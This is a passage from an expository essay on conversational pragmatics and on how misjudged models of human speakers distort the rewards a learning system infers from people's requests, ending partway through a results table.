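The rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes does not measure how often speakers say too little, because it includes problems caused by noise and inattention, where the speaker may have said enough. It also leaves out misunderstandings that nobody noticed or that the listener chose to ignore. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who questions a phrase may offend the speaker or reveal his own ignorance, so he may pretend to understand and hope that the meaning becomes clear later.

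Rank and medium also affect who asks. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite Ragan's (1983) study of job interviews, in which interviewers often broke off to clarify something and applicants never did. They also cite Cohen (1985), who had people explain to a partner, by telephone or by typing, how to assemble a water pump. Those on the telephone were more likely to ask the partner explicitly to find a part before going on. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) describes repairs there as "widely initiated but often uncompleted". The rate for families and friends talking at home is therefore a poor guide to the rate in typed conversations with strangers or with a machine.

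### First requests as drafts

A speaker who expects questions may say only part of what she means at first. A woman who tells a letting agent that she wants "somewhere cheap" may be starting with the price and expecting the agent to ask about the rest. A learner that treats this as her complete request will take the omission of size or location as evidence that she doesn't care about them.

We can add such speakers to the earlier calculation for this request. The pragmatic learner began at even odds, assumed that a woman who also cared about quiet would say only "somewhere cheap" 1/3 of the time, and ended up 75 per cent sure that she didn't care about it. Now suppose that half of all flat-hunters speak as the learner assumed, while the other half always open with the price, whatever else they want. The probability that someone who cares about both says only "somewhere cheap" is then:

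(1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1) = 2/3

The learner should be only 60 per cent sure that she doesn't care about quiet, since 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If everyone opened with the price, the learner could infer nothing from her silence and should stay at 50 per cent.

The tangram game doesn't tell us what share of real flat-hunters speak in drafts. But it does suggest that a learner should give more weight to an omission later in a conversation than at the start. If the agent asks whether noise matters and she says no, he has a direct answer. If he asks only whether there is anything else, her "no" is still better evidence than her original silence, though she may not have thought of noise, or may not want to keep him. (Language models can also ask clarifying questions, which would give the people using them a similar second chance.)

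A learner that treats a speaker's first request as complete, rather than as a draft, can misread what the speaker says later. If someone looking for a flat mentions quiet only after seeing one above a bar, the learner may conclude that she has changed her mind, when she may have wanted quiet all along.

### Agreed names that people keep

Conversation partners can keep using a description they have settled on even after they no longer need its detail. Brennan and Clark (1996), in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, had pairs match pictures of everyday objects over several rounds. When the pictures included several shoes, speakers needed a specific name such as "the loafer". Later, when only one shoe was left, "the shoe" would have been enough, but speakers often kept the specific name. They were more likely to keep it if they had used it several times, and less likely if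 they were talking to someone new.

Brennan and Clark call such an agreement a conceptual pact. The speaker proposes a way of looking at the object, the listener accepts it, and both then rely on it. According to Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), what the two have accepted adds to their common ground. Using the old name breaks Quantity-2 if we count only the objects now in view, but it may keep the listener from wondering whether "the shoe" is something new.

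The tangram results fit this account. Fewer figures remained as each round went on, so the director needed less detail to single one out. In the first round, descriptions shortened by 4.6 words with each position, about 11 per cent of their average length. By the sixth, they shortened by only 0.4 words, or 5 per cent, as the names had become less dependent on which figures were left. Part of this drop may be because sixth-round descriptions averaged only about eight words and had little room to get shorter.

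A learner that sees only the latest utterance cannot tell an agreed name from a fresh choice of words. Suppose a couple call one of three flats "the quiet one" to distinguish it from two on busy roads, and keep calling it that after the other two are no longer options. A learner that joins the conversation at this point may infer that quiet is what they care about most. The full transcript should help but may not be enough. In Schober and Clark (1989), an overhearer of a tangram game matched the figures less accurately than the matcher, who could ask questions. A machine that learns from records of other people's conversations is in the overhearer's position.

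### Speakers who withhold information

The anthropologist Elinor Ochs Keenan (1976), in *The universality of conversational postulates*, described a community in Madagascar where speakers often withhold what they know. She wrote that they "regularly provide less information than is required by their conversational partner" (quoted in Prince). In one of her examples, someone asks where a man's mother is, and he answers that she is either in the house or at the market. In an English-speaking setting, we would probably infer that he doesn't know which, just as Grice's A infers that B doesn't know which town C lives in. Keenan reported that listeners in this community don't usually infer this.

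She attributed this to news being scarce and valuable there. Someone who has learned something new enjoys prestige for as long as others know that he has information they lack, so he is reluctant to give it away. When information is easy to get, speakers do supply it.

Prince (1982), in *Grice and Universality*, replied that Keenan's examples support Grice. If the son gains prestige by withholding his mother's whereabouts, his listener must realise that he could have said more. The listener can realise this only by comparing his answer with what a fully informative speaker would have said, which is what Quantity-1 describes. The listener has reached a different conclusion, that the son is keeping something back.

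Prince makes a similar argument about another example, in which someone asks how to open a door and is told that it won't open unless one opens it from the inside. This would be literally true even of a permanently sealed door. If the listener concludes that the door will open from the inside, he has inferred more than the words mean. Prince concludes that the listener must be relying on something like Quantity-1. But Prince acknowledges that Keenan didn't report what the listener believed, so this part of the reply depends on a guess about that belief.

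Prince says what would count against Quantity in Madagascar, though she offers no new observations from there. Researchers would have to find listeners who hear that some people left early and don't infer that others stayed, and who hear "I'll give you five dollars if you mow the lawn" and don't infer that they will get nothing if they don't mow it. Keenan's evidence doesn't address these inferences. According to the published summary of her paper, Keenan still thought Grice's analysis useful, provided that researchers compare cultures carefully.

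In Prince's view, a maxim could hold even in a culture where every speaker always violated it, as long as listeners drew conclusions from the violations. But a machine has to draw the right conclusion, which depends on how often speakers withhold information and why. If informed people often give vague answers, a vague answer is only weak evidence of ignorance. A listener who grew up in the community knows this, but a speaker model fitted to data from elsewhere would not account for it.

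Keenan's fieldwork established that withholding information was a recognised practice and offered a reason for it, but it didn't provide a rate that a modeller could use. The practice may also have varied within a single village. *Norm-makers, norm-breakers* (Keenan, 1974) reports that people in a Malagasy community were expected to avoid confronting others directly, but that women often broke this norm. Men dominated the situations that called for indirect speech, while women dominated those that called for directness. A modeller who used a single model for all Malagasy speakers would therefore probably misinterpret many of them.

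Linguists still disagree about how far Grice's maxims apply across cultures. In *Universals in semantics*, von Fintel and Matthewson (2008) predict that the mechanisms Grice described are universal. Senft (2008) disagrees, based on 15 months of fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, where he found the maxims of Quality and Manner "more or less irrelevant" to speakers. His claim, which concerns different maxims from Keenan's, is hard to take literally, since Prince points out that people without any maxim of Quality could never learn anything from what others told them. The disagreement may be partly about whether a maxim is a habit of speakers or an assumption listeners make.

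Keenan's examples are about news rather than wants, but people everywhere have reasons to hide some of what they want. A tenant haggling over the rent won't volunteer the most she would pay, so a learner that took her first offer as her limit would be wrong.

### Rounding the time

A speaker can also depart from the exact truth to be more useful. Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling the Time*, asked strangers in public places for the time and recorded whether they answered with a multiple of five minutes. Almost everyone with an analogue watch did, though only about a fifth of the answers would be multiples of five if nobody rounded.

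People with analogue watches might round because a dial is hard to read to the minute. But more than half of those with digital watches also rounded, although reading out the display would have been easier, so they were not just saving themselves effort. Van der Henst and colleagues suggest that they rounded to make the answer easier for the listener to use, since few people who ask the time in the street need it to the minute.

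Van der Henst and colleagues tested this by varying what the asker said. Strangers rounded much less when he mentioned that his watch was wrong. When he said he had an appointment at a certain time, they rounded less if it was only minutes away. Because the researchers changed the asker's apparent need and left the rest of the situation alone, they could show something about why people round, as well as how often. They also knew the real time, so they could tell what an exact answer would have been, which Keenan often could not. The rates apply to brief encounters with a stranger who wants one simple fact.

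Strictly speaking, "ten past four" is false at eight minutes past, so rounding seems to break the maxim of Quality. A defender of Grice can answer that everyone understands "ten past" to mean roughly ten past, in which case it is true. Either way, a listener who takes the number as exact will be wrong. This matters for stated limits, since someone who asks for a flat under £900 may well be glad to see one at £910, and a literal learner would never show it to her. (The choice between true and useful statements also arises when people give advice about rewards.)

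### Kindness and self-presentation

Politeness gives speakers another reason to be inexact. In *Universals in language usage*, Brown and Levinson (1978) compared polite speech in three unrelated languages and found striking similarities in how people phrase it. They attributed these to a shared motive, politeness, which they took to include friendliness and formality. *Evolutionary social psychology of off record indirect speech acts* argues that the usual explanation for indirect speech, that it saves face or avoids embarrassment, explains very little until we know what "face" is and why people care about it.

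In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) modeled a speaker with such motives. The speaker's goals are to inform the listener, to be kind to him, and to appear both honest and kind. They tested the model with short stories in which, for example, someone asks a friend's opinion of a performance that the friend thought was bad. Participants chose what the friend would say if she wanted to be informative, kind or both. When she wanted both, they often chose indirect remarks such as "It wasn't terrible". A model with all three goals matched their choices better than models with only some of the goals.

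To see how kindness changes what a listener can infer, we can add it to the RSA speaker rule, leaving out self-presentation for simplicity:

Speaker: S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × ((1 − k) × log L0(s | u) + k × V(u)))

V(u) is how pleased a literal listener would be, on average, after hearing the utterance, and k is the weight that the speaker gives to kindness. Suppose an agent has shown a woman a flat. She may dislike it, find it tolerable or love it, which the agent would value at 0, 1 and 2. "I don't like it" is true only if she dislikes the flat, and "I love it" is true only if she loves it. "It isn't perfect" is true if she dislikes it or finds it tolerable. A literal listener would consider those two equally likely, so the utterance has a V of 0.5. We set α to 4.

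If she dislikes the flat and cares only about informing (k = 0), she says "It isn't perfect" 6 per cent of the time. If she gives equal weight to kindness (k = 0.5), she says it 40 per cent of the time. If she finds the flat tolerable, it is the only true thing she can say, so she always says it. The agent's conclusion on hearing it therefore depends on which kind of speaker he has in mind:

| Speaker the agent assumes | Chance that she dislikes the flat |
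|---|---|
| Cares only about informing | 6% |
| Cares equally about kindness | 29% |

An agent who assumes she is only trying to inform him will be 94 per cent sure that she finds the flat tolerable, and may book a second viewing she doesn't want. He would underestimate her dislike even though she said nothing false.

Yoon and colleagues' results don't show what k should be for a real customer. Their participants read a story that stated an imaginary speaker's goal, and chose what the speaker would say from a few ready-made sentences. In ordinary talk people don't announce how kind they mean to be, so "It isn't perfect" could come from a frank woman who quite likes the flat or a polite one who hates it. The agent will learn more from whether the customer comes to the second viewing.

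## What a wrong speaker model does to an inferred reward

An agent who takes "It isn't perfect" for a frank remark when the customer is being polite has the wrong speaker model. Misspecification is this kind of mismatch between the speaker model a learner assumes and how the person really speaks. Speakers depart from Grice's maxims for many reasons, but the effect is always that some utterance is more or less likely, given what the person wants, than the learner assumed. The damage to the inferred reward depends on which utterance the learner misjudged.

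### Silence and mention in an invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A learner wants to know whether quiet matters to a woman looking for a flat, and starts at even odds. It assumes that she will mention quiet 95 per cent of the time if it matters to her and 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. If she says nothing about noise, the probability that quiet matters to her is:

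0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95) = 0.05

Now suppose that real speakers mention quiet only 60 per cent of the time when it matters to them, so they leave it out 40 per cent of the time. The learner should then have concluded:

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) = 0.30

A learner that ignored her silence would have stayed at 0.50, which is also wrong. We can compare the two errors by their log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the truth. It penalises confident mistakes heavily. On average, the loss from ignoring silence is 0.09 nats (the unit of log loss) higher than that of the best possible answer, while the loss from the pragmatic answer is 0.32 nats higher. The two do equally well when the omission rate for features that matter is about 26 per cent. Speakers in the picture games omitted far less than this, and the hospital interns may have omitted more. If speakers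 really do mention quiet 95 per cent of the time, ignoring their silence as a precaution adds 0.49 nats.

The way mistakes are scored can reverse which learner does better. If the learner only has to guess whether quiet matters, it guesses "no" at a probability of either 0.05 or 0.30, so the wrong speaker model does no harm. The model can do harm when missing a wish is worse than catering to one that isn't there. Suppose that giving a noisy flat to someone who needs quiet is k times as bad as needlessly restricting the search to quiet flats. At the correct probability of 0.30, the agent should look for quiet flats whenever k is above 2.4. The pragmatic learner does so only when k is above 19, while the learner that ignores silence does so whenever k is above 1. The pragmatic learner therefore makes the wrong choice when k is between 2.4 and 19, a much wider range than the other learner's,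 which runs from 1 to 2.4.

Redundancy, by contrast, makes the learner too confident that quiet matters when a speaker mentions it. If speakers omit as rarely as the learner assumed but mention quiet 30 per cent of the time when it doesn't matter, the correct probability after a mention is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 0.76, but the learner will conclude 0.95. The table shows the correct probability that quiet matters for each kind of speaker.

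| Real speakers | After silence | After a mention |
|---|---|---|
| As the learner assumed | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Mention quiet 60% of the time when it matters | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Mention quiet 30% of the time when it doesn't matter | 0.07 | 0.76 |

Omission mainly distorts what a learner infers when a speaker doesn't mention something. It makes someone who wants quiet eight times as likely to leave that unmentioned, but only about a third less likely to mention it. Redundancy mainly distorts what the learner infers when a speaker does mention something.

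In this arithmetic, omission is no worse than redundancy, since the calculation for silence mirrors the one for mention. But a request leaves out many more things than it mentions. Suppose there are twenty such features and ten of them matter to the woman. If she mentions these ten at the 60 per cent rate, she will leave out four on average, while the pragmatic learner will expect fewer than one of the unmentioned features to matter.

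### Literal and pedagogic humans and robots

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer when a robot doesn't know whether a person is trying to teach it. They studied this in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff but only the human knows the reward function. The robot must infer the reward function from the human's behaviour, so she has a reason to make that behaviour informative. The payoff can be either the reward the robot later earns or the accuracy of its inference.

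A literal human does what is best by her own reward function, perhaps with some noise. A literal robot assumes the human acts this way. A pedagogic human chooses actions to teach the literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is teaching.

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic human always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot then sees the human walk on the pavement. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes the human is literal assigns a probability of 2/3 to grass being forbidden. A robot that assumes the human is pedagogic is certain of it. Like a pragmatic learner, it treats what the human didn't do as evidence, since a pedagogic human would have used the grass if it were allowed.

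The literal robot does this too, though less strongly, so it isn't quite the same as a literal learner. If it heard the woman ask for "somewhere cheap" and assumed she had picked a true request at random, it would be 67 per cent sure that she doesn't care about quiet, compared with 50 per cent for the literal learner and 75 per cent for the pragmatic learner.

Milli and Dragan rank the four pairs by their payoff U, naming the human first:

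U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The proof has three steps, one for each inequality:

1. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to the pedagogic human, so a literal robot can't do better with her.
2. The pedagogic human by definition does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does.
3. The literal robot is by definition the best response to the literal human, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with her.

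It follows that mistaking a literal human for a teacher is never better than mistaking a teacher for a literal human. We can check this on the grass example by scoring each robot's belief with log loss, if grass is allowed half of the time:

| Human | Robot | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.20 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.48 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | Infinite |

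The last figure is infinite because the pedagogic robot is sometimes certain of something false.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish that robots should be literal. The two mismatched pairs contain different humans, and a designer chooses only the robot. Part of the difference between the pairs is because a teacher is easier to learn from. The pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one with a teacher, and the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one with a literal human. The better choice depends on how common teachers are and how much performance each robot loses with the wrong human, and the ranking doesn't include either quantity.

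The losses from a wrong speaker model can be small. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) simulated speakers who described one picture out of five by its colour, shape or both to a listener with an imperfect grasp of the words. With a wordy speaker, a literal listener chose correctly 85.5 per cent of the time and a pragmatic listener 85.6 per cent. With a terser speaker, the figures were 80.5 and 81.2 per cent. The pragmatic listener used a model of the wordy speaker, which was wrong for the terse one, but it still did slightly better than the literal listener. The speaker's extra words affected accuracy far more than the listener's reasoning did.

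The ranking also covers only two kinds of human, literal and pedagogic. Someone who tries to tell the robot everything but forgets about noise is not literal, and she may not count as pedagogic either, because her attempt to teach may leave the robot worse off. If she is neither, the proof doesn't apply to her.

### Whether a person can correct the robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a pedagogic robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate, and so gives them more control. In their example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and only the human knows which of two shapes they are building. At one point she can place a block on top or at the side. One shape requires the side, while the other can follow from either move. If the literal robot starts with belief b in the first shape and sees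 her choose the side, its belief rises to at most:

2b / (1 + b)

If she places a block at the side, a robot that initially gave the shape she wants a probability of 1/4 raises it to 0.4. It still considers the other shape more likely, so it completes that one. Placing the block on top would rule out the shape she wants, so no move available to her will get this robot to build it. A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have signalled this by building upwards, so it takes a block at the side as a request for her shape.

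If the first shape is the goal a quarter of the time, a pedagogic human and a pedagogic robot always build the right shape. The literal robot succeeds 75 per cent of the time with either human, because it always builds the second shape, which is more likely. The pedagogic robot succeeds only 62.5 per cent of the time with a literal human, because half of the literal humans who want the second shape place their block at the side for no particular reason. These figures agree with Milli and Dragan's ranking, but only the pedagogic robot ever builds the first shape.

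So the choice depends partly on whether people will learn how the robot interprets them. A daily user may well learn this, but a customer making a single request can't. The ceiling on the literal robot's belief should also matter less in speech, where a person can usually add a few words to clarify what she means, if she realises she needs to.

### A test on sixty people's demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people recruited online. The data record movements on a grid and include no speech. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. Every point was worth two cents. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others also read that a learner would watch their demonstration and then play on a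 different grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. These participants more often visited several safe colours and looped back over safe tiles, presumably to show the learner that those colours were safe.

Each robot then guessed which of the eight reward functions a person had. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Contrary to the theory, the literal robot also did at least as well as the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach. This second difference was not statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that the pedagogic robot gained nothing from the teaching it was built to use.

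When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, as expected. The problem was therefore the mismatch between the model and real teachers. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal one for only 70.0 per cent of the people asked to teach, whereas the literal model fit better for 89.7 per cent of the people who weren't asked to. If the two groups were equal in size, 70.0 per cent is 21 people out of 30, and the true share could be anywhere from about half to over four-fifths.

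This mixture of people explains part of the result. When 30 per cent of the simulated teachers behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, and the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop would still have left the pedagogic robot more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

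They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two styles from move to move. The best mixture for the whole group was half and half, though individuals varied widely. Even a model with 1 per cent of one style and 99 per cent of the other fitted far better than either pure style, presumably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to some of the things people did.

### Why better predictions can give worse inferences

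Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot the mixture model, which predicts people's moves much better, but the robot inferred rewards no more accurately. To explain how this can happen, they use a made-up dataset of nine items, which we restate as nine customers of a letting agent. Three customers want a low price, and two of them say "cheap" while one says "nice". The other six want quiet, and four of them say "quiet" while two say "nice".

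In both speaker models, people who want a low price say "cheap" 2/3 of the time and "nice" 1/3 of the time. The models differ in what people who want quiet say. The last two columns show the probability each model assigns to the nine remarks when the wishes are known, and to the nine wishes when only the remarks are known.

| Model | Quiet-seekers who say "quiet" | Quiet-seekers who say "nice" | Nine remarks | Nine wishes |
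|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.0033 | 0.125 |
| B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.0008 | 0.148 |

Model A predicts the remarks four times as well, but model B is better at inferring the wishes. "Cheap" and "quiet" settle the matter under both models, so only the three customers who say "nice" make a difference. Model A gives each of them even odds, for a total of (1/2)³. Model B gives 2/3 to wanting quiet, which is right for two of the three, for a total of (1/3) × (2/3)². (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but only two of these customers want quiet.)

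However, the example relies on a second error: the learner starts at even odds, although twice as many customers want quiet as want a low price. Model A describes exactly how each group speaks and does worse only because of these starting odds. Model B's mistake happens to compensate for them. If the learner started with the right odds, model A would give quiet a probability of 2/3 after hearing "nice", model B would overshoot to 4/5, and model A would be better at both tasks.

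Testing a speaker model on how well it predicts what people say can miss the error that matters most to reward learning. A prediction score counts every kind of error, while inferring a wish depends on how much more likely a remark is under one wish than under another. A model that badly misjudges how often people say "please" will predict requests poorly, but it may still infer wishes well if people say "please" equally often whatever they want. Another model may predict nearly every word correctly and still misjudge how often people who want quiet forget to mention it.

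### Overestimating how far ahead the speaker is thinking

Milli and Dragan's robots learned from movements. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated a similar error with words, using the mushroom guide from their other paper. The guide knows what every feature of a mushroom is worth and sees the first patch, which contains three of nine kinds of mushroom. She can tell the learner which mushroom to pick, or describe a feature by giving it a value from −2 to 2. Her horizon H is the number of patches she has in mind, and she chooses her words by their usefulness U over all of them:

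U = U(present patch) + (H − 1) × U(average future patch)

With a horizon of 1, the speaker often gives an instruction or exaggerates a feature's value, since a false description does no harm if it leads the learner to the right mushroom. With a horizon above 2, she uses only descriptions, and as the horizon lengthens, she increasingly prefers true descriptions that will be useful later.

A pragmatic listener who knows the speaker's horizon gets more reward in future patches than a literal listener does, and gains most when the horizon is short. Sumers and colleagues then fixed the speaker's horizon at 1 and let the listener assume a longer one. This listener generalised too far from what the speaker said and got less reward than the literal listener. For example, if she calls spotted mushrooms excellent just to get him to pick the one at his feet, he takes this as advice for every patch.

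*Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, describes the same kind of mistake in simulated movements. A person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A learner that assumes she sees both infers that the larger reward is worth little more to her. In these simulations, using the wrong model of an irrational person harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

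As a remedy, Sumers and colleagues tested a listener that treated the horizon as unknown. It started with equal probabilities for horizons of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, and inferred the horizon and the rewards together. Its conclusions were more cautious, and it avoided the losses from assuming too long a horizon. The study had no human speakers, so it doesn't show what horizons people have or whether a listener could infer them from what people say.

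We can apply the same remedy to the example of the woman who doesn't mention quiet. Suppose a learner thinks she is equally likely to be a speaker who mentions a wish 95 per cent of the time or one who does so 60 per cent of the time. After her silence, the learner assigns a probability of 0.19 to quiet mattering. The table shows how much each learner's log loss exceeds that of the best possible answer for that speaker.

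| Learner | Answer after silence | Speakers mention 95% | Speakers mention 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 95% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Ignores silence | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Is unsure which | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The unsure learner does better than the one that ignores silence, whichever speaker it learns from, and performs only slightly worse than the one that assumes 95 per cent. A designer therefore doesn't have to choose between trusting silence fully and ignoring it. But the benefit depends on including roughly the right kinds of speaker among the possibilities the learner considers.

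### How sensitive reward inference is to small errors

The speaker model in these examples is wrong by a wide margin, but even a nearly correct model of a person can fail in the worst case. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this for continuous actions in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any set of observed actions, there could be a person who differs from the assumed model by as little as we like, and whose reward function the learner would still get badly wrong. This worst case is contrived, because the person deviates from the model at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe.

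Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring bound on the expected squared error in the inferred reward. Under a certain condition, this error is at most (2/c) × D, where D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's behaviour and c is a constant that depends on the models. Roughly, the condition is that once an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it doesn't become more attractive again as that reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

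Speech may well break this condition. As quiet becomes more important to a woman, she at first becomes more likely to mention it. But if it is so central to her life that she thinks it obvious, as it might be for a night worker who sleeps during the day, she may become less likely to mention it. The guarantee would then fail for the wishes that matter most to her.

Hong and colleagues found in experiments that smaller errors in the learner's model of the human went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. This held for several simulated biases and for a model of human play built from ten people's attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. But they improved the learner's model of these people by mixing in more and more of the correct model. Researchers who add one psychological finding at a time cannot move directly towards the correct model in this way, and the example of the nine customers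 shows that improving predictions can make inferences worse.

Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some misspecification is unavoidable outside very narrow domains, so the useful question is which errors a method can tolerate. They cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that being wrong about which options a person was choosing between can be catastrophic. A speaker's silence about something raises this problem, because a woman who never thought of noise wasn't choosing between "somewhere cheap" and "somewhere cheap and quiet".

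Some errors are much milder. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, within limits, a learner that misjudges how noisily a person acts will get only the scale of her reward function wrong. If she is twice as consistent as the learner assumed, it will infer rewards twice as large as her true ones, in the same order of preference. This result doesn't extend to the RSA model, where the wrong α changes what the listener infers from a word the speaker didn't use, as in the urn example.

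More data corrects only some errors. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies an observer who infers the value of several options by watching someone else learn about them. If the observer is wrong about how uncertain that person was at the start, the error generally shrinks as observations accumulate. If the observer is wrong about the rule that turns that person's beliefs into choices, some error remains. A speaker model is a rule of this kind, and when a speaker omits something, more data can even increase the error. If the woman makes the same request to a second agent and again forgets to mention quiet, a learner that treats the two omissions as independent will lower its probability from 0.05 to 0.003. The correct answer is still 0.30, because the same lapse produced both omissions.

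Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. Many of its algorithms are also highly sensitive to errors in the assumed link between preferences and choices, according to Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. Given enough data, their method reaches the right answer if either this link or the reference policy (a language model that the training uses as its baseline) is correct. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead uses a language model to estimate how likely each human judgement is to be biased, and trusts the suspect ones less. This improved the learned rewards even when the estimates were imperfect, though the paper warns that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly say is paternalistic. A system that learns from spoken wishes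 could similarly give less weight to what a hurried request leaves unsaid.

Designers can also try to change how people behave. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier to teach, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests three ways of getting people to judge as the algorithm assumes. These include training people in the assumed model and rewording the question, though rewording had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

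### Listeners who learn how a speaker talks

Human listeners adjust their assumptions to the speaker. *A model of rational interlocutors* describes an experiment by Grodner and Sedivy (2011) on phrases such as "the tall cup", which normally lead a listener to expect a shorter cup nearby. Listeners did not draw this inference when they had reason to doubt that the speaker chose "tall" deliberately. In another experiment, people who had heard a speaker leave out a necessary adjective learned to expect incomplete instructions from that speaker more generally.

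*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026) tested whether language models adjust in this way. Three models from 2025 built coloured block structures from written instructions, some of which left out the colour or number of blocks. The natural inference is to repeat the colour or number from the previous structure. This was always right for one scripted speaker, but for only four of the other speaker's twelve incomplete instructions. The models saw the intended structure after each attempt, so they could learn the difference between the speakers.

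The models learned it only partly. With the unreliable speaker, Claude Opus 4.5 still made the natural inference 92.4 per cent of the time, the same rate as with the reliable one. GPT-5.1 did so 79 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70 per cent. GPT-5.1 and Gemini reported lower confidence with the unreliable speaker, but Claude's hardly changed.

In a second version, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. Asking and then building correctly therefore earned 5 points, which is better than guessing unless the guess is at least 75 per cent likely to be right. A model with accurate information about both speakers would ask the unreliable one about all twelve incomplete instructions and the reliable one about none.

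| Model | Questions to the reliable speaker | Questions to the unreliable speaker | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 almost never asked, and the other models asked both speakers about equally often. So even when a model detected that its assumptions about a speaker were failing, it did not use this to decide when to ask. People playing a similar game received no answers to their questions, but the half who asked at least once still asked more often with the unreliable speaker (37.1 per cent of trials) than with the reliable one (27.5 per cent).

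## Experiments in which machines infer rewards from people's words

Simulations can show how a wrong speaker model causes errors, but not how well a learner does with real people's words. Three experiments from 2020 to 2022 tested this by giving people a reward function to convey in words, then comparing it with what a machine inferred. In all three, learners that assumed something about the speaker did better than learners that didn't, but much of the gain came from inferences that rely very little on Grice's theory.

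### Teaching a robot by chat

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) recruited 208 people online and paired them as teachers and learners. The learner steered a robot that collected coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each, but only the teacher could see their values. Pink squares might be the best objects for one teacher and the worst for another. Each pair played ten levels. In each one, the learner had eight seconds to collect objects, which was enough to reach one corner of the screen, and the teacher then had unlimited time to write anything to the learner.

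Teachers evaluated what the learner had done ("Not a good move") in 63 per cent of levels. They described the rewards ("I think Yellow is bad") in 34 per cent, and said what the learner should have done ("Top left would have been better") in only 6 per cent. They tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

The literal learner in this experiment works out which features a message is about, f, and gives the message a score s between −30 and 30 for how positive its wording is. It then assumes that the score reflects the value of those features:

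s = f · w + noise

Here w is the list of feature values the learner is estimating. "The light-blue squares are high valued" scores 13, which, with the paper's settings, raises the robot's estimate for blue squares from 0 to about 12.7. "Good job" spreads the credit over whatever the robot has just collected.

The pragmatic learner adds two biases. The first applies to messages that name something without praising or criticising it, such as "pink circles". The learner assumes that the teacher means "pink circles are good" and gives the message a score of 15. Sumers and colleagues justify this by Grice's maxim of Quantity, arguing that speakers save words. The literal learner lacks this bias, so it gives the message a score of zero and infers that pink circles are worth nothing. The bias corrects this serious error while assuming little about the speaker.

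The second bias is an inference from what the teacher doesn't mention. After each message, the learner also updates every feature that the message was not about, using a score of −30. Sumers and colleagues justify this by Relation, reasoning that if teachers describe what matters, unmentioned features are not useful for the decision. But a teacher could say only relevant things and still leave out something important, so the inference also needs Quantity-1. The update also goes further than its justification, because −30 is the lowest score on the scale and the learner therefore treats unmentioned features as bad, not just unimportant. Even features that the teacher praised earlier lose value until she mentions them again. This could mislead the learner when people stop repeating something because they think the listener has accepted it.

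To compare the learners, Sumers and colleagues had 148 new people each teach one of three machines: the literal learner, the pragmatic learner, or a neural network trained on the games between humans. They also replayed the messages from those games to each machine. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the highest possible score.

| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
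| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
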